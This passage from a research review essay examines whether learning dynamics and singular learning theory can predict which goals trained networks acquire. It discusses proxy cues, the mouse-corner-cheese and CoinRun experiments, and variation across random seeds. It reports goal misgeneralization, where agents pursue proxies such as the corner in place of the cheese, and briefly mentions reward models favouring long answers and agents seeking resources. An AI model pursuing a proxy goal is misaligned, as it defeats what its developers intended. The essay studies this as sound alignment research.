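The strength of the evidence for the method varies by network. For diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights, Kunin and colleagues prove that the method gives the correct sequence as the initial weights shrink to zero. For fully connected linear networks, they have a conjecture that agrees well with simulations. In a linear attention model that learns to fit a line to examples in its input, the method closely predicts the training curve, and the model first learns the directions in which the data vary most. The method also explains the order in which one network learned the components of modular arithmetic.

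The method has been harder to connect with everyday training. Real networks often have smooth loss curves, so the method may apply only in special conditions. Kunin and colleagues suggest that a smooth curve could be the sum of very many small steps, but their theory does not establish this. Simon and colleagues concede that each solvable nonlinear model covers part of the problem and that no common framework unites the models.

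### Predicting features from a real text

The best test on natural data so far concerns word2vec, an older program that represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training pulls together the embeddings of words that occur near each other and pushes unrelated ones apart. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) replaced word2vec's loss with an approximation that is accurate for small embeddings and chose convenient weights for the word pairs. This let them derive the course of training from the text's statistics.

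Everything depends on a table with one entry for each pair of words i and j:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and PᵢPⱼ is the probability if words occurred independently. The entry is 0 for words that appear together as often as they would by chance, about 0.67 for words that appear together twice as often as that, and −2 for words that never appear together. The model learns the table's main directions of variation (its eigenvectors) one at a time, starting with the strongest. Each follows the same S-shaped curve as a mode in the linear network and takes a time roughly inversely proportional to its strength.

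Karkada and colleagues tested this on 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The calculated learning curves closely matched those of the simplified model, even though the real training used small batches and larger initial weights than the theory assumes. The first three features corresponded to biography, government and geography. The words nearest to the biography feature were names such as Jones, Scott and Michael. Word2vec itself learned the same three features first, and its later features, for topics such as warfare, also matched the simplified model's apart from small changes in order. By the hundredth feature, neither model's features had an obvious meaning.

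The final embeddings were also similar in quality. On a standard test of analogies, such as "France is to Paris as Japan is to Tokyo", word2vec scored 68.0% and the simplified model 65.1%. Embeddings calculated directly from the table, without any training, scored 66.3%, while the best earlier method of this kind scored 50.6%. The calculation took about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card.

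This prediction is much more specific than one of a learning rate or a loss. Given only the text and the settings, a researcher can list the features in the order the network will learn them. But the features are numerical directions, and people had to look at the nearest words to recognize one as "government". Some concepts people care about also do not correspond to a single feature. The difference between "went" and "going", for example, was spread over a few strong features and many noisy ones.

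The prediction also depends on how training weights the word pairs. Word2vec's recommended settings happen to be close to the solvable case, but the researchers do not know which features the model learns under an arbitrary weighting. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that, in a simplified model of next-word prediction, one reweighting of the loss makes all the components develop at the same time, so the text alone does not determine the order.

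### What language models learn first

Large language models are too complicated for these calculations, but researchers can observe the order in which they learn. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. They compared each model's predictions with n-gram probabilities, the chances of a word given the n − 1 words before it. A unigram probability is the word's frequency, and a bigram probability also depends on the previous word.

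In three kinds of network (transformers, Mamba and RWKV), predictions most closely matched unigram probabilities early in training, then bigram probabilities, then those of longer sequences. The researchers trained all three kinds on the same text in the same order, with six random seeds each. From step 80 onwards, the word probabilities from any two networks had a correlation of at least 0.93. Three simple measures (a word's frequency, its n-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context) explained up to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions.

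A coarse theory could aim to predict this striking regularity, although Michaelov and colleagues measured the order and did not derive it. But the regularity holds in ordinary text, so, like the loss, it could fail to reveal a difference in goals that appears only in rare situations.

Other experiments fit the same broad pattern. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026), models trained on artificial grammars learned broad categories of words before the narrower categories inside them, whatever order the categories came in. Saxe and colleagues' linear networks also learn broad distinctions first when the data form a hierarchy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues review studies in which small transformers learn n-grams before more elaborate abilities, including continuing a pattern from earlier in the text and matching nested brackets.

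What a model learns early does not always shape its final behaviour. Michaelov and colleagues found that models' predictions moved away from short n-grams as training continued, and moved further in larger models. But some early features last. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) identifies a single direction in a model's activations that encodes how common each word is. This direction forms within a few thousand training steps in the Pythia models, whose developers released snapshots from throughout training, and it is still present in the finished Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

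The most detailed recent evidence comes from Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They followed 12 concepts, such as parts of speech, types of noun and word frequency, through 19 snapshots of two Pythia models. For each concept, they trained a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts the concept from the model's activations, and identified the directions it used. They then measured how much the prediction loss depended on those directions. If a concept's directions make up 1% of a layer's dimensions but account for 4% of the squared gradient, they have four times the share expected by chance, which gives a score of log₂ 4 = 2. Concept Energy is this score minus the score of a control probe trained on random labels.

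The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest improvement in the probe for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. This suggests that the loss begins to act on a concept before a probe can read it well, so Concept Energy might eventually give some warning of what a model is about to learn. But the timing does not seem to follow an orderly sequence. Most of the seven grammatical and semantic categories peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 of a 143,000-step run. For some concepts, including word frequency, the score rose again much later, whereas the linear theory predicts that each mode rises once and then levels off. Wang and colleagues also had to choose the 12 concepts in advance, so the method can track a suspected feature but cannot list what the model will learn.

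### When two cues always agree

The order of learning matters for goals if a network can satisfy its training data with whichever feature it learns first. The following example is an illustration, not an experiment. A model must output +1 or −1, and its input contains two cues that always agree in training. The proxy cue has size 2 and the intended cue has size 1, so the input is (2, 1) when the answer is +1 and (−2, −1) when it is −1. A linear model with weights w₁ and w₂ fits the training data perfectly whenever

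2w₁ + w₂ = 1

The weights (0, 1) satisfy this condition and use only the intended cue, and the weights (½, 0) use only the proxy. Gradient descent from zero finds neither. Every training example changes the weights in proportion to (2, 1), so they move along that line until they reach

w = (2, 1)/5

These weights have the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) of all the weights that fit the data. When the cues conflict, with the proxy indicating −1 and the intended cue +1, the input is (−2, 1). The output is then −4/5 + 1/5 = −3/5, so the model follows the proxy.

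Training did not indicate which cue was intended, and the proxy determined the output when the cues conflicted only because it was larger. If an engineer shrank it from 2 to ½, the same procedure would give the weights (0.4, 0.8), and the output in a conflict would be +0.6, matching the intended cue. Salience can therefore determine which cue prevails when the data do not distinguish them, and here a simple theory predicts both the result and a way to change it.

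Because the cues always agree in training, they belong to a single mode, and the order in which modes are learned can't separate them. How strongly the proxy dominates depends on the architecture. In a diagonal linear network, each cue has its own pair of weights, and the proxy's pair grows faster. If the weights in each pair start equal, with a product of 0.001, training ends with a product of about 0.489 for the proxy and 0.022 for the intended cue. When the cues conflict, the output is then about −0.96. In the terms of Kunin and colleagues, the intended cue no longer has any utility once the proxy has removed the error, so the network stops learning it even though it is perfectly informative.

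Experiments with nonlinear networks have produced results at least as extreme. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports tests on artificial data and on images that combined handwritten digits with photographs. The data contained a simple feature and more complex ones, each enough on its own to give the right answer. The networks relied entirely on the simple feature. They still classified perfectly when the complex features were scrambled, but their accuracy fell to about chance when the simple one was.

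The choice of optimizer can change which of two features a network relies on. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained an image network on handwritten digits, adding to each image one bright pixel whose position also identified the digit. They then tested the network on images in which the digit and the pixel disagreed. It followed the digit more often after training with ordinary gradient descent on small batches, but followed the pixel more often after training on the same images with Muon.

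The linear theory suggests why. A simplified version of Muon makes p and q grow at the same constant speed for every mode, so a = pq grows roughly as t², and a mode of strength s takes time proportional to √s. In suitable units, a mode of strength 1 finishes at time 1 and a mode of strength 3 at time 1.73, so the weaker mode now finishes first. But when Dragutinović and colleagues made the misleading pixel brighter, gradient descent concentrated on the pixel, and Muon became the better choice for learning the digit. Predicting which cue a network will rely on therefore requires knowing the cues, their relative strengths, and the optimizer.

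In another experiment, the optimizer affected whether a linear network found a general rule at all. The network received the numbers 1 to 4 in seven different codes and had to produce the matching output through one of seven output channels. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of code and channel. Networks trained with gradient descent and with simplified Muon both fitted those 14 perfectly, but only the gradient descent network also handled the other 35. The Muon network had memorized each combination separately.

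Later training can also overturn an early preference. Suppose the cues conflict in 2% of the examples in the two-cue problem, and the intended cue gives the right answer in those cases. The only weights that fit every example are then (0, 1), which ignore the proxy. Gradient descent on the single-layer model will reach these weights, but it learns what the cues have in common about 78 times as fast as it corrects the error that the conflicts reveal. The model therefore relies on the proxy early on and stops doing so only after much more training. A small share of levels with randomly placed coins had a similar effect in CoinRun, although nobody has shown that the mechanism was the same.

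Responding to a cue is also different from pursuing a goal. The linear model responds to its input but does not steer towards any outcome, whereas the CoinRun agent kept moving to the right, getting past enemies and pits that it had to handle differently in each level. The difference may be small in simple environments such as Brown and Young's mazes, where the agents' preferences for colours and shapes predicted most of what they pursued.

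Natural data rarely come with a list of modes. Karkada and colleagues could calculate one for word2vec because its training depends only on how often pairs of words occur together. No comparable list exists for CoinRun, where "go right" might correspond to the sight of the end wall, a habit of pressing one button or something else. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the agent's moves determine which situations it encounters, so the correlations that set the order of learning change as it learns.

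## Can a measure of complexity predict which of two goals training will favour?

Predicting the order of learning requires a list of features, which nobody has for most tasks. Singular learning theory is meant to work without one. It measures each solution's complexity and weighs that against the loss to predict which of two solutions an ideal learner would prefer. If the two solutions correspond to different goals, this also predicts which goal the learner would favour. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for Bayesian learning, so applying it to networks trained by gradient descent is an extrapolation.

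### Free energy and the local learning coefficient

A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of weights. It begins with a prior φ(w), which gives the plausibility of each possible set of weights w before any data arrive. After n examples, it multiplies the prior by a factor that favours weights with low loss:

p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) exp(−nLₙ(w))

Here Lₙ(w) is the average loss on the n examples. The result is called the posterior. Because n multiplies the loss, a small advantage in loss matters more as the number of examples grows.

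To compare two solutions, theorists add up the posterior over all the weights near each one. The total depends on how low the loss is and on how much room there is near the bottom. A solution that needs every weight to be exactly right occupies a narrow hole, while one that leaves many weights free occupies a broad basin. The free energy F is minus the logarithm of this total, before the posterior is scaled to add up to 1. Watanabe showed that when n is large,

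F ≈ nLₙ(w\*) + λ log n

where w\* is the solution at the bottom of the basin and log is the natural logarithm. A lower free energy means a higher probability. The number λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC.

The LLC measures how quickly the room runs out as the standard rises. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights around w\* whose loss is within ε of the loss at w\*. Then, as ε approaches zero,

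λ = −log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)]

With one weight and a loss of w², the acceptable values lie between −√ε and √ε. Halving ε shrinks this range by a factor of √2, or half a bit, so λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, the bottom is flatter and λ is ¼. A weight that has no effect adds nothing to λ. If d weights each had to take one definite value, λ would be d/2, but real networks contain so many redundant and interchangeable weights that λ can be much smaller. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that, in this theory, a solution with a smaller λ is simpler, whatever the number of weights.

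### A simple solution against an accurate one

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the formula to compare a simple but misaligned solution u with a complex but aligned solution v. Subtracting one free energy from the other gives the logarithm of the odds in favour of u:

log [p(u)/p(v)] ≈ n(ℓ(v) − ℓ(u)) + (λ(v) − λ(u)) log n

Here ℓ is the loss of each solution. The complexity term is positive, which favours u. If the aligned solution v has the lower loss, the loss term is negative, which favours v. Since n grows faster than log n, the loss term eventually outweighs the complexity term, but perhaps not before training ends.

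Suppose the loss gap is 0.01 and the complexity gap is 10, equivalent to 20 extra weights that must each take a definite value. The learner favours the simple solution until n/log n reaches 10/0.01 = 1,000, at about 9,100 examples. A thousand examples later, the odds are nearly 8,000 to 1 in favour of the aligned solution. Theorists call such an abrupt switch a phase transition, after changes like the freezing of water.

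With a loss gap of 0.001, the switch comes at about 117,000 examples. If the two solutions have equal loss, the switch never comes, and the odds in favour of the simple one are n¹⁰ to 1 after n examples, or 10⁴⁰ to 1 after 10,000. Loss was equal in this way in CoinRun when the coin was always at the end of the level.

Suppose the loss gap comes from rare examples that distinguish the two goals, and the wrong behaviour adds 1 to the loss on each. A gap of 0.01 then means that one example in a hundred distinguishes the goals, and the switch comes after about 91 distinguishing examples. A gap of 0.001 means one in a thousand, and the switch comes after about 117. For the ideal learner, therefore, the number of distinguishing examples matters much more than their share of the data.

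Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect aligned solutions to be more complex than misaligned ones. Human values involve many contingent rules and edge cases, while a shortcut that complies on most training inputs could use fewer effective parameters. This is a plausible argument about λ, but they do not measure λ for an aligned and a misaligned model.

### The mouse, the corner and the cheese

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the theory to reinforcement learning and test it on an agent with a choice between two goals. They replace the loss with regret, the shortfall in expected reward compared with the best possible policy. One example is now a whole episode of play. Because the agent's policy changes during training, episodes from earlier policies are weighted by how likely the current policy would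 be to make the same moves. They prove that the free energy has the same form as before:

F ≈ nG + λ log n

where G is the regret. The main result requires that no episode can earn more than the best policy would expect to earn from the same starting point. This holds in a deterministic environment if the network can represent an optimal policy, but it excludes most games of chance.

The formula leads to two predictions about agents trained by gradient descent. Regret should stay level for long periods and then fall suddenly, and the LLC should rise at each fall.

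Their test environment is an 11 by 11 grid in which a mouse has to find cheese. The reward for reaching the cheese shrinks by a factor γ with each extra step. In a fraction α of episodes the cheese is in a random square, and in the rest it is in the top-left corner. There are only 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly.

When α is zero, the agent learns to go to the corner wherever the cheese is. When α is one, it has no reason to prefer the corner. In between, the agent often passes through three phases. The researchers estimated the LLC in each phase for 25 agents with different random seeds, using α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98:

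| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lies on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Regret fell sharply at each change of phase while the LLC rose sharply, a pattern that Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases". The LLC was not just the regret in different units, because the averages for the three phases did not lie on a straight line. It also did not track the overall size of the weights, which grew steadily. During phase 3, the LLC estimate slowly fell although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues think that training was simplifying how the network implemented the same policy.

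If they had stopped the run they describe after 2,000 updates, the mouse would have been heading for the corner even though the reward was for the cheese. They connect this with goal misgeneralization and argue that an ideal learner can choose the wrong goal at that stage, because the better policy does not yet earn enough extra reward to justify its complexity. The usual view is that an agent with the wrong goal has not finished learning the right one. They suggest that their explanation could also account for why reward models learn to prefer long answers, and why an agent might seek resources in every environment instead of learning a separate policy for each. The mouse experiment does not test either idea.

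They estimated the LLC again using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, which tests more directly whether a summary quantity can reveal a goal. In those episodes, the phase 2 and phase 3 policies both have zero regret, so neither score nor route quality can distinguish them. Yet the LLC estimate often spiked or changed direction when the agent moved from phase 2 to phase 3. Geometry measured on data that do not distinguish the goals may therefore contain some information about which goal the agent has. But these estimates varied much more than the earlier ones, both between seeds and within a phase, so nobody could yet use them to identify a particular agent's goal.

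The predictions that succeeded were qualitative. The formula also predicts how many episodes the agent should take to switch from phase 2 to phase 3, which can be roughly checked against the reported figures. The phase 2 policy misses the cheese in about 71% of the arrangements with random placement, so its regret is about 0.37 with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. The complexity gap is 329 − 126 = 203, so the switch should come when n/log n reaches about 540, at roughly 4,600 episodes. The agent had still not reached phase 3 after 2,000 updates. Each update used a batch of episodes, so with three or more per batch, the agent had already trained on more than 4,600.

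This mismatch does not refute the theory, since Elliott and colleagues do not claim to know how training steps correspond to n. Reward also has no natural scale, unlike the loss in supervised learning, which is a logarithm of a probability. Multiplying every reward by ten would make the regret gap ten times larger and the predicted switch much earlier, without changing λ. The predicted order, from simple to complex, is therefore firmer than the predicted timing.

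Elliott and colleagues did find a regularity in the timing, but by fitting a formula to the results. The number of updates before the change from phase 1 to phase 2 was close to

−180 + 688α + 15/(1 − γ)

and the largest error was about 9%. With γ = 0.98, this gives about 850 updates for α = 0.4 and 990 for α = 0.6. The direction is awkward for the theory, because they argue that a higher α gives the agent more incentive to leave phase 1, and yet it left later. Some settings also removed phase 2 altogether. With γ = 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, the agents went directly from phase 1 to phase 3.

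### Changing the objective changes the goal

The mouse's environment comes from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who used a version with walls inside the grid and studied how to stop the agent from learning the proxy goal. They also built two other mazes. In one, the cheese usually sat on a dish, and the proxy was to go to the dish. In the other, the mouse needed keys to open chests, and the proxy was to collect keys whether or not it needed more.

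They compared ordinary training with practical versions of their adversarial method. Ordinary training maximizes the average reward over a fixed mixture of levels. The adversarial versions try to minimize the largest regret by storing high-regret levels and training on them more often, and one version also makes small random edits to the stored levels.

Under ordinary training, the agent followed the proxy goal in the corner and key mazes unless about 10% or more of the training levels distinguished it from the true goal. In the dish maze, 1% was enough to prevent this. In the corner maze, every regret-based method trained the agent to follow the true goal with only 1% of such levels, and some worked with fewer. The network and the available levels were the same, so changing the training objective was enough to change the goal the agent followed.

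The free energy formula may explain this. The proxy policy, which ignores the cheese, has high regret on the levels that distinguish the two goals. These methods therefore select those levels more often, which raises the policy's average regret. In the worked example above, raising the loss gap tenfold brought the switch forward from 117,000 examples to 9,100.

Another result from Abdel Sadek and colleagues fits the formula less well. If the number of distinguishing levels mattered more than their share, ordinary training should eventually teach the agent the true goal even when such levels are rare. But when they trained the agent for substantially longer in the dish maze, it became only slightly more robust. It may be harder for gradient descent than for an ideal learner to leave a solution that already works most of the time.

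The regret-based methods also failed for reasons that have little to do with complexity. They depend on the best possible score for each level, which in practice they estimate from the best score so far. In the key maze, these estimates were so misleading that the method with edits did worse than ordinary training, although it did well when the researchers supplied the exact best scores. The edits in the main experiments could not turn an ordinary level into one that distinguished the goals. When the researchers allowed such edits, the method could prevent misgeneralization even if the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels. These methods also depend on the reward being correct in the rare levels that distinguish the goals, which may not be true outside a maze.

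### Gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling

The theory compares whole regions of weights, as if training could move freely between them. Gradient descent starts at one point and follows the local slope, so it may never reach the region with the lowest free energy. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) calls the idea that gradient descent finds the solutions the posterior favours "a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

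The hypothesis has some theoretical support. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) analyses gradient descent with added random noise as it drifts among equally good solutions. The noise pulls the weights towards the more singular solutions, which have more free directions, and the pull becomes extremely strong close to them. This is encouraging for ties like the one in CoinRun, but it does not establish that gradient descent trades loss against complexity at the rate in the formula.

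Experiments also offer some support. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a study by Carroll and colleagues (2025) in which small transformers learned to fit lines to examples in their input. The networks first approached a general solution with a low estimated LLC, then moved to a memorized one with a higher LLC, as the posterior would as n grows. Other researchers have used the LLC to follow circuits as they form. But according to *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026), only empirical evidence so far links a particular solution's LLC to its performance on new data, and the proofs for the original, non-local coefficient apply only to Bayesian learning.

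λ is also hard to measure. Researchers cannot calculate the volume of a basin in a large network, so they start from the trained weights, run gradient descent with added noise and a constant pull back to the start, and measure how far the loss rises on average. The rise is small if many directions are free. The fast version of this procedure is not guaranteed to be unbiased, as *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) acknowledges, although it agreed with a slower standard method on a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) tested several versions on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, for which theorists know the exact answer, and found that versions that adapt their step size did best.

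Estimates of this quality can separate an LLC of 28 from one of 329, but they might not separate two goals of similar complexity. Even a small difference in λ would decide between goals that fit the training data equally well. The formula is also an approximation that becomes exact only with infinite data. The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that the error could be enormous for networks with very many weights and a limited dataset.

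### Simplicity in weights and simplicity in words

A perfect Bayesian learner might not favour the goal a person would call simpler, even if λ were measured perfectly. This is the core of Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), which argues that what a learner tends to infer from limited data depends on its prior and on the map from its weights to the functions they compute. Singular learning theory includes very little about either, so in Skalse's view it cannot explain why neural networks generalize well.

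Skalse's example was an artificial learner that fits polynomials, with each coefficient given by a product of parameters. He intended x⁴ to have a lower λ than a simpler curve, so that training would favour x⁴. Daniel Murfet, who works on the theory and co-authored several of the studies above, was not sure that this example worked, but agreed that somebody could build one that did.

A smaller example shows the problem. Suppose a learner has to find one coefficient c, and the loss is the squared error in c. If the learner stores c directly as a weight w, then c = 0 and c = 1 both have λ = ½. But if it stores c as 1 + w³, the loss around c = 1 is w⁶, which is very flat, so λ is only ⅙. Around c = 0, λ is still ½. By this measure, 1 is simpler than 0 for the second learner, purely because of how it stores the number.

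Murfet replied that λ measures how hard it is, within a particular network, to refine weights that are already almost right, and was never meant to measure the complexity of a function in the abstract. In his view, singular learning theory comes close to explaining how a model with more weights than data can generalize at all, but it is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. Skalse answered that this was "basically exactly" his criticism. He also accepted that his polynomial was a pathological case and that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in real neural networks.

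Skalse was not troubled by the gap between gradient descent and Bayesian learning, because experiments had found the two to be quite similar, but Murfet thought the gap was larger. Skalse objected more strongly to the reliance on infinite data, since classical theory already explains why almost any learner generalizes with enough data. Murfet considered this an empirical matter and noted that the formula had worked surprisingly well for small models with little data. Another commenter argued that the symmetries in the polynomial example are the same everywhere, whereas a network has extra symmetries where its function is simple. For instance, if two neighbouring straight pieces of the function line up, the network can move the join between them without changing the function.

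The length of a goal's description in English is a poor guide to its λ. "Go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" are about equally short, but the corresponding policies had LLC estimates of 126 and 329. The likely reason is that a mouse heading for the corner can mostly ignore where the cheese is, while one heading for the cheese must combine two positions that both vary. In a language model, a goal's complexity would presumably depend on what the model already represents, so "be honest" might be simple or complex. Researchers have to measure case by case whether misaligned solutions in language models really are more efficient and stable than aligned ones.

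### Predicted in advance or recognized afterwards

Elliott and colleagues predicted the staircases before looking for them, but not the goals. They chose an environment in which earlier agents had already learned to prefer the corner, sorted the policies into phases after seeing many training runs, and measured λ on agents that already had those policies. The theory ranks solutions that somebody has already identified, and nothing in it produced "head for the corner, but collect the cheese on the way" as a candidate.

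To predict which goal training will favour, we would need to know λ for each goal before any network had learned it. This may be possible for very small networks. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives exact formulas for λ in shallow networks whose neurons square their input, for both lazy and rich training, and uses them to compare solutions that memorize the training data with solutions that generalize. We are still far from having comparable formulas for a network that plays CoinRun.

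Wang and Murfet came closest to an advance test, though they studied rules instead of goals. They trained small transformers to judge whether a sequence of brackets is correctly formed. The training data left out every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "))((", so two rules fit the data perfectly. The rule they call Nested checks that the brackets match up properly, while Equal-Count only compares the totals. Testing a network on the omitted sequences shows which rule it has learned, because Nested rejects them and Equal-Count accepts them.

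Wang and Murfet first took 30 networks ranging from one rule to the other and estimated how each training sequence would change λ for each solution. They used these estimates to find sequences that should make one rule more complex relative to the other. For example, sequences that are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end should raise λ for Nested. Both rules reject these sequences, so adding more of them gives no direct evidence for either rule, but the theory predicts that it will push networks towards Equal-Count.

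They then trained 100 new networks on each version of the data. On the original data, the networks averaged 31% accuracy on the omitted sequences, with most following Equal-Count and some following Nested. On the version designed to make Nested more complex, all 100 followed Equal-Count and accuracy averaged 0.4%. This is a strong result because the researchers changed how the networks generalized without showing them any examples on which the rules disagree.

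The opposite change worked less well. Wang and Murfet added sequences meant to raise λ for Equal-Count, and average accuracy rose from 31% to 50%, as intended. But the new data instead lowered λ for both solutions, and by much more for Nested. They suggest that their method, which assumes very small changes to the data, may have been inaccurate for a change this large.

The networks trained on the original data also show that gradient descent is far from the ideal learner. For that learner, when losses are equal, a complexity gap of only 1 should give odds of n to 1, so nearly every network should learn the same rule. Instead, some networks learned one rule and some learned the other. In earlier experiments on the task, the proportions depended on the architecture, the random initial weights and the penalty on large weights. Unless the two complexities were almost equal, λ changed the odds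 but did not determine which rule a network learned. The method also needed networks that had already learned each rule, so an engineer applying it to goals would have to know the unwanted goal and already have a network that pursued it.

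## Is a learned goal a macroscopic property, or does it depend on microscopic detail?

In Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment, networks trained on the same data learned different rules, and measuring complexity helped only to predict the odds. If goals behave in the same way, a coarse theory could not say which goal a particular network will learn. Much depends on whether a learned goal is a macroscopic variable, a summary quantity that can stand in for the details of the network. To qualify, a goal would have to pass three tests:

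1. Training runs with the same recipe (the same architecture, data and settings) but different random seeds lead to the same goal.
2. Small changes to the weights or the training data leave the goal alone, unless they change something that the theory itself keeps track of.
3. Once an observer knows the goal, finer detail about the network adds little to predictions of its behaviour in new situations.

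The pressure of a gas passes all three, since it is the same in any two tanks filled in the same way and does not depend on where particular molecules are. Heating the gas changes the pressure, but this is not a failure because the theory includes temperature.

### Gases, cracks and magnets

A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* pointed out that behaving like a gas is a very generic property, whereas the fracture strength of a material can depend on the particular sample. For example, the stress that breaks a pane of glass is roughly proportional to 1/√a, where a is the length of its worst crack. If two panes have the same composition and density, but the worst crack in one is four times as long, that pane is about half as strong. An engineer has to find the crack to predict the pane's strength, because averages over the whole pane do not reveal it.

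The commenter thought that deep learning has more of a spectrum between these extremes, because there are so many choices of data, architecture and hyperparameters. (Physicists call insensitivity to such details universality, and explain it with renormalization.)

A magnet is an intermediate case. The atoms in a piece of iron act like tiny magnets that tend to line up with one another. Let m be their average alignment, from −1 (all pointing down) to +1 (all pointing up). In the simplest theory, each atom responds to the average of all the others, and m has to satisfy

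m = tanh(mT_c/T)

where T is the temperature and T_c is a critical temperature that depends on the material. Above T_c the only solution is m = 0, so the iron is not magnetized. At 80% of T_c there are two stable solutions, m = 0.71 and m = −0.71. The theory therefore predicts how strong the magnet will be but not which way it will point. As the iron cools, a tiny fluctuation tips it one way, and the atoms then hold one another in place. A weak magnetic field at that moment can make one direction much more likely.

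The direction of a magnet fails the first test, because identical pieces of iron can end up pointing opposite ways. It passes the third, because knowing the direction is enough to predict, without examining the atoms, how a nearby compass will behave. If goals are like this, a theory might list the goals that training can produce and give the probability of each. Researchers would still have to examine the finished network to find out which one it has.

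Such a theory would need more than the "average-case predictions" that Simon and colleagues want from learning mechanics, because an average may not describe any individual case. For example, the directions of many magnets can average to zero even though each magnet points in a particular direction.

### Do different seeds lead to the same behaviour?

The classic experiment on random seeds used BERT, a language model from Google. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the initial weights of a small final classifier and the random grouping of the training examples.

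The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples of the same kind. The researchers then tested cases in which the subject and object swap. For instance, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on these cases ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) explains that the more successful copies used the grammar of the sentences, while the others treated them more or less as unordered collections of words. It also cites Juneja and colleagues (2022), who found that the two groups occupy separate basins of the loss. Training therefore seems to lead each copy to one of a few distinct outcomes at random.

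Some variation between seeds is an artefact of the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT on another language task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but this would fall to an estimated 0.21 points with unlimited test questions. Most of the "lucky" seeds had just done well on those particular questions. For the larger model, the standard deviation was 2.24 points and would fall only to an estimated 2.08, so nearly all the variation reflected real differences between the trained models. The gap between 0% and 66.2% in McCoy and colleagues' experiment is far too large to be an artefact of the test.

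*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines a different property, namely whether researchers can prove that small changes to an input will not alter a network's answer. Seeds that did well on one set of handwritten digits also did well on a second set, with a correlation of at least 0.966. On the Mars Frost dataset, the correlation fell as low as 0.311. The ranking of seeds on one test may therefore be a poor predictor of their ranking on another.

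Language models trained from scratch with different random seeds turn out alike in some respects. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how the components of a small model respond to different kinds of token, and the maps from four seeds have very similar large-scale structure. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures how much models with different seeds disagree about the next token. After a brief initial phase, the models quickly became more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models converged faster in this last phase, and the smallest never did. The models agreed more on frequent words and function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words. If the situations that reveal a goal are rare, they may be among those in which the models agree least.

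Models with equal scores can also disagree on individual cases. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with two copies of a model that are both 60% accurate but overlap in only 20% of their predictions. In its experiments on standard language tasks, both overall scores and individual predictions varied significantly between seeds.

Reinforcement learning may be even less repeatable. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports on agents that learned to reach assigned goals in an 8 by 8 environment. Although the training recipe was identical, their success rates in the final evaluation ranged from about 0.26 to 0.67. Two agents with training scores of 0.39 and 0.40 scored 0.67 and 0.43 respectively in that evaluation. Because the goals were assigned, these figures measure competence, not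 which goal an agent prefers.

*Why2Speak* (2026) measures something closer to a difference in disposition. It trained models with a reward for either accuracy or faithful reasoning, then scored how strongly each model's behaviour depended on its reasoning. Across three seeds, the scores were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 with the accuracy reward, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 with the faithfulness reward. The scores varied more between seeds than between rewards, so a single run could easily have led to the wrong conclusion about the reward's effect.

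A learned goal can therefore pass the first test, but doesn't always. The CoinRun agents consistently ran to the right across seeds, perhaps because that goal was much easier to learn than the alternative. The BERT copies differed from one another in the rules they learned, as did the bracket networks, but a rule for classifying sentences is only a rough stand-in for a goal.

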